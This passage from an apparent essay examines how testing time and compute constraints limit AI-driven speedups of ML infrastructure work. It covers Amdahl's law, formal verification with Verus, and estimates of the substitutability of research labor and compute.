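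Injected faults, and simulated failure histories such as those Google used for Decoupled DiLoCo, let agents run as many trials as they want. The agents will then find software that handles the simulated failures, including any unrealistic ones. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they searched for a way to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw. Programs scored on only one pattern of availability during the search did worse on other patterns. More varied tests reduced the problem, but for recovery software, people would have to supply that variety.

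Mathematical proof could replace some of the waiting. Zheng and colleagues want agents to prove that their programs meet a precise specification. The tool Verus checks such proofs for programs written in Rust. A proof covers every possible order of events, including orders that would come up once in a million steps, which matters for race conditions because tests easily miss them. In one of the group's trials, an agent wrote fast code for shared memory that passed its tests, and only manual inspection revealed a data race.

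Writing proofs takes a lot of work but doesn't require a cluster. An earlier verified operating system had 13 times as much proof as code. Zheng and colleagues say powerful models such as GPT-6 Astra can handle this difficulty, although writing proofs uses substantially more tokens than writing the code.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. Suppose one shows that a recovery protocol never loses a gradient when any one replica stops. If the proof assumes that GPUs add correctly, it does not apply to a chip that adds incorrectly. Agents could therefore make much faster progress on the logic of recovery than on detecting faulty hardware.

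### How much faster the work could get

Even if every test is worth its cost, testing can limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose tests take a share f of the project's time, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

This is known as Amdahl's law. The table uses s = 30.

| Share of time spent on tests | Speedup of the whole project |
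|---|---|
| 5% | 12 times |
| 30% | 3.1 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times |

The conclusion follows if the tests stay the same. A faster kernel belongs near the top of the table because the team can test it on one GPU in seconds, while a new way of restarting 100,000 GPUs belongs near the bottom because the team has to wait for the cluster between attempts.

Researchers with more time to think might design better tests. Forethought asked five researchers to imagine that 30 copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated that overall AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, far less than the 900-fold increase in labor. They expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because writing the code takes most of the time in a small experiment.

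The researchers disagreed widely about how much time they could save by running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, which is the question that matters most for infrastructure. One said 5%, and another said experiments would go ten times as fast. For infrastructure, the savings depend on the change being tested, because a smaller test works well for a matrix multiplication but badly for network congestion.

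### Can research labor replace compute?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data to address the general question by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and labor. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research output however much labor a company adds.

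They infer σ from how companies responded to prices:

ln(research compute / workers) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2, then when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2% more compute per worker. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 (27 observations in total) give σ = 2.58, so labor and compute look like good substitutes.

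Whitfill and Wu then assume that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which become more expensive as models grow. They replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full run, x is 1,000. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor would be useless without more experiments.

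The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research as on training in every year. This assumption keeps the ratio in the second formula constant, even though the near-frontier version is about that ratio. They warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

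Later work leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model but says it could be a strong complement to research labor.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the case that labor can do more than the pessimistic estimates imply. It uses a parameter ρ, equal to 1 − 1/σ. If labor and compute have equal weight and ρ is negative, unlimited labor can speed up progress by at most

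2^(−1/ρ)

An estimate from US manufacturing, ρ = −0.4, gives a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Forethought considers this implausibly low and thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or more. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the software. ATTUNE's agent already stops slow runs early, and infrastructure engineers already work on optimizing the software.

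Another of Forethought's arguments applies less well to timing tests. Forethought points out that when AI algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. That helps with experiments that train a model to a certain level of ability, but not with a timing test that has to occupy 16,384 GPUs for half an hour. Faster start-up would help, because cutting a test from 30 minutes to ten would let the cluster run three times as many.

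Forethought acknowledges the objection that efficiency gains don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments. It replies that smaller experiments may be enough, and that AI kept progressing over the past decade even as the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. It still considers a hard compute bottleneck plausible, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. The argument from the past decade is weaker for infrastructure, because engineers learned a good deal from the production runs themselves.

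A test of infrastructure speed needs nearly as many GPUs as a frontier training run, but for much less time. Half an hour is 1/2,592 of Llama 3's 54 days, so x in Whitfill and Wu's formula is about 2,600. If a company had a third as much compute for research as for training, it could run 864 half-hour tests on the full cluster, or about 80 campaigns like the scaled-up one from Amazon. Other research needs some of that compute too, but there is enough for skilled agents to make real progress on speed. However, a change that might slowly harm what the model learns can require a test almost as long as the training run itself. In that case x is close to 1, and the same compute budget isn't enough for even one test.
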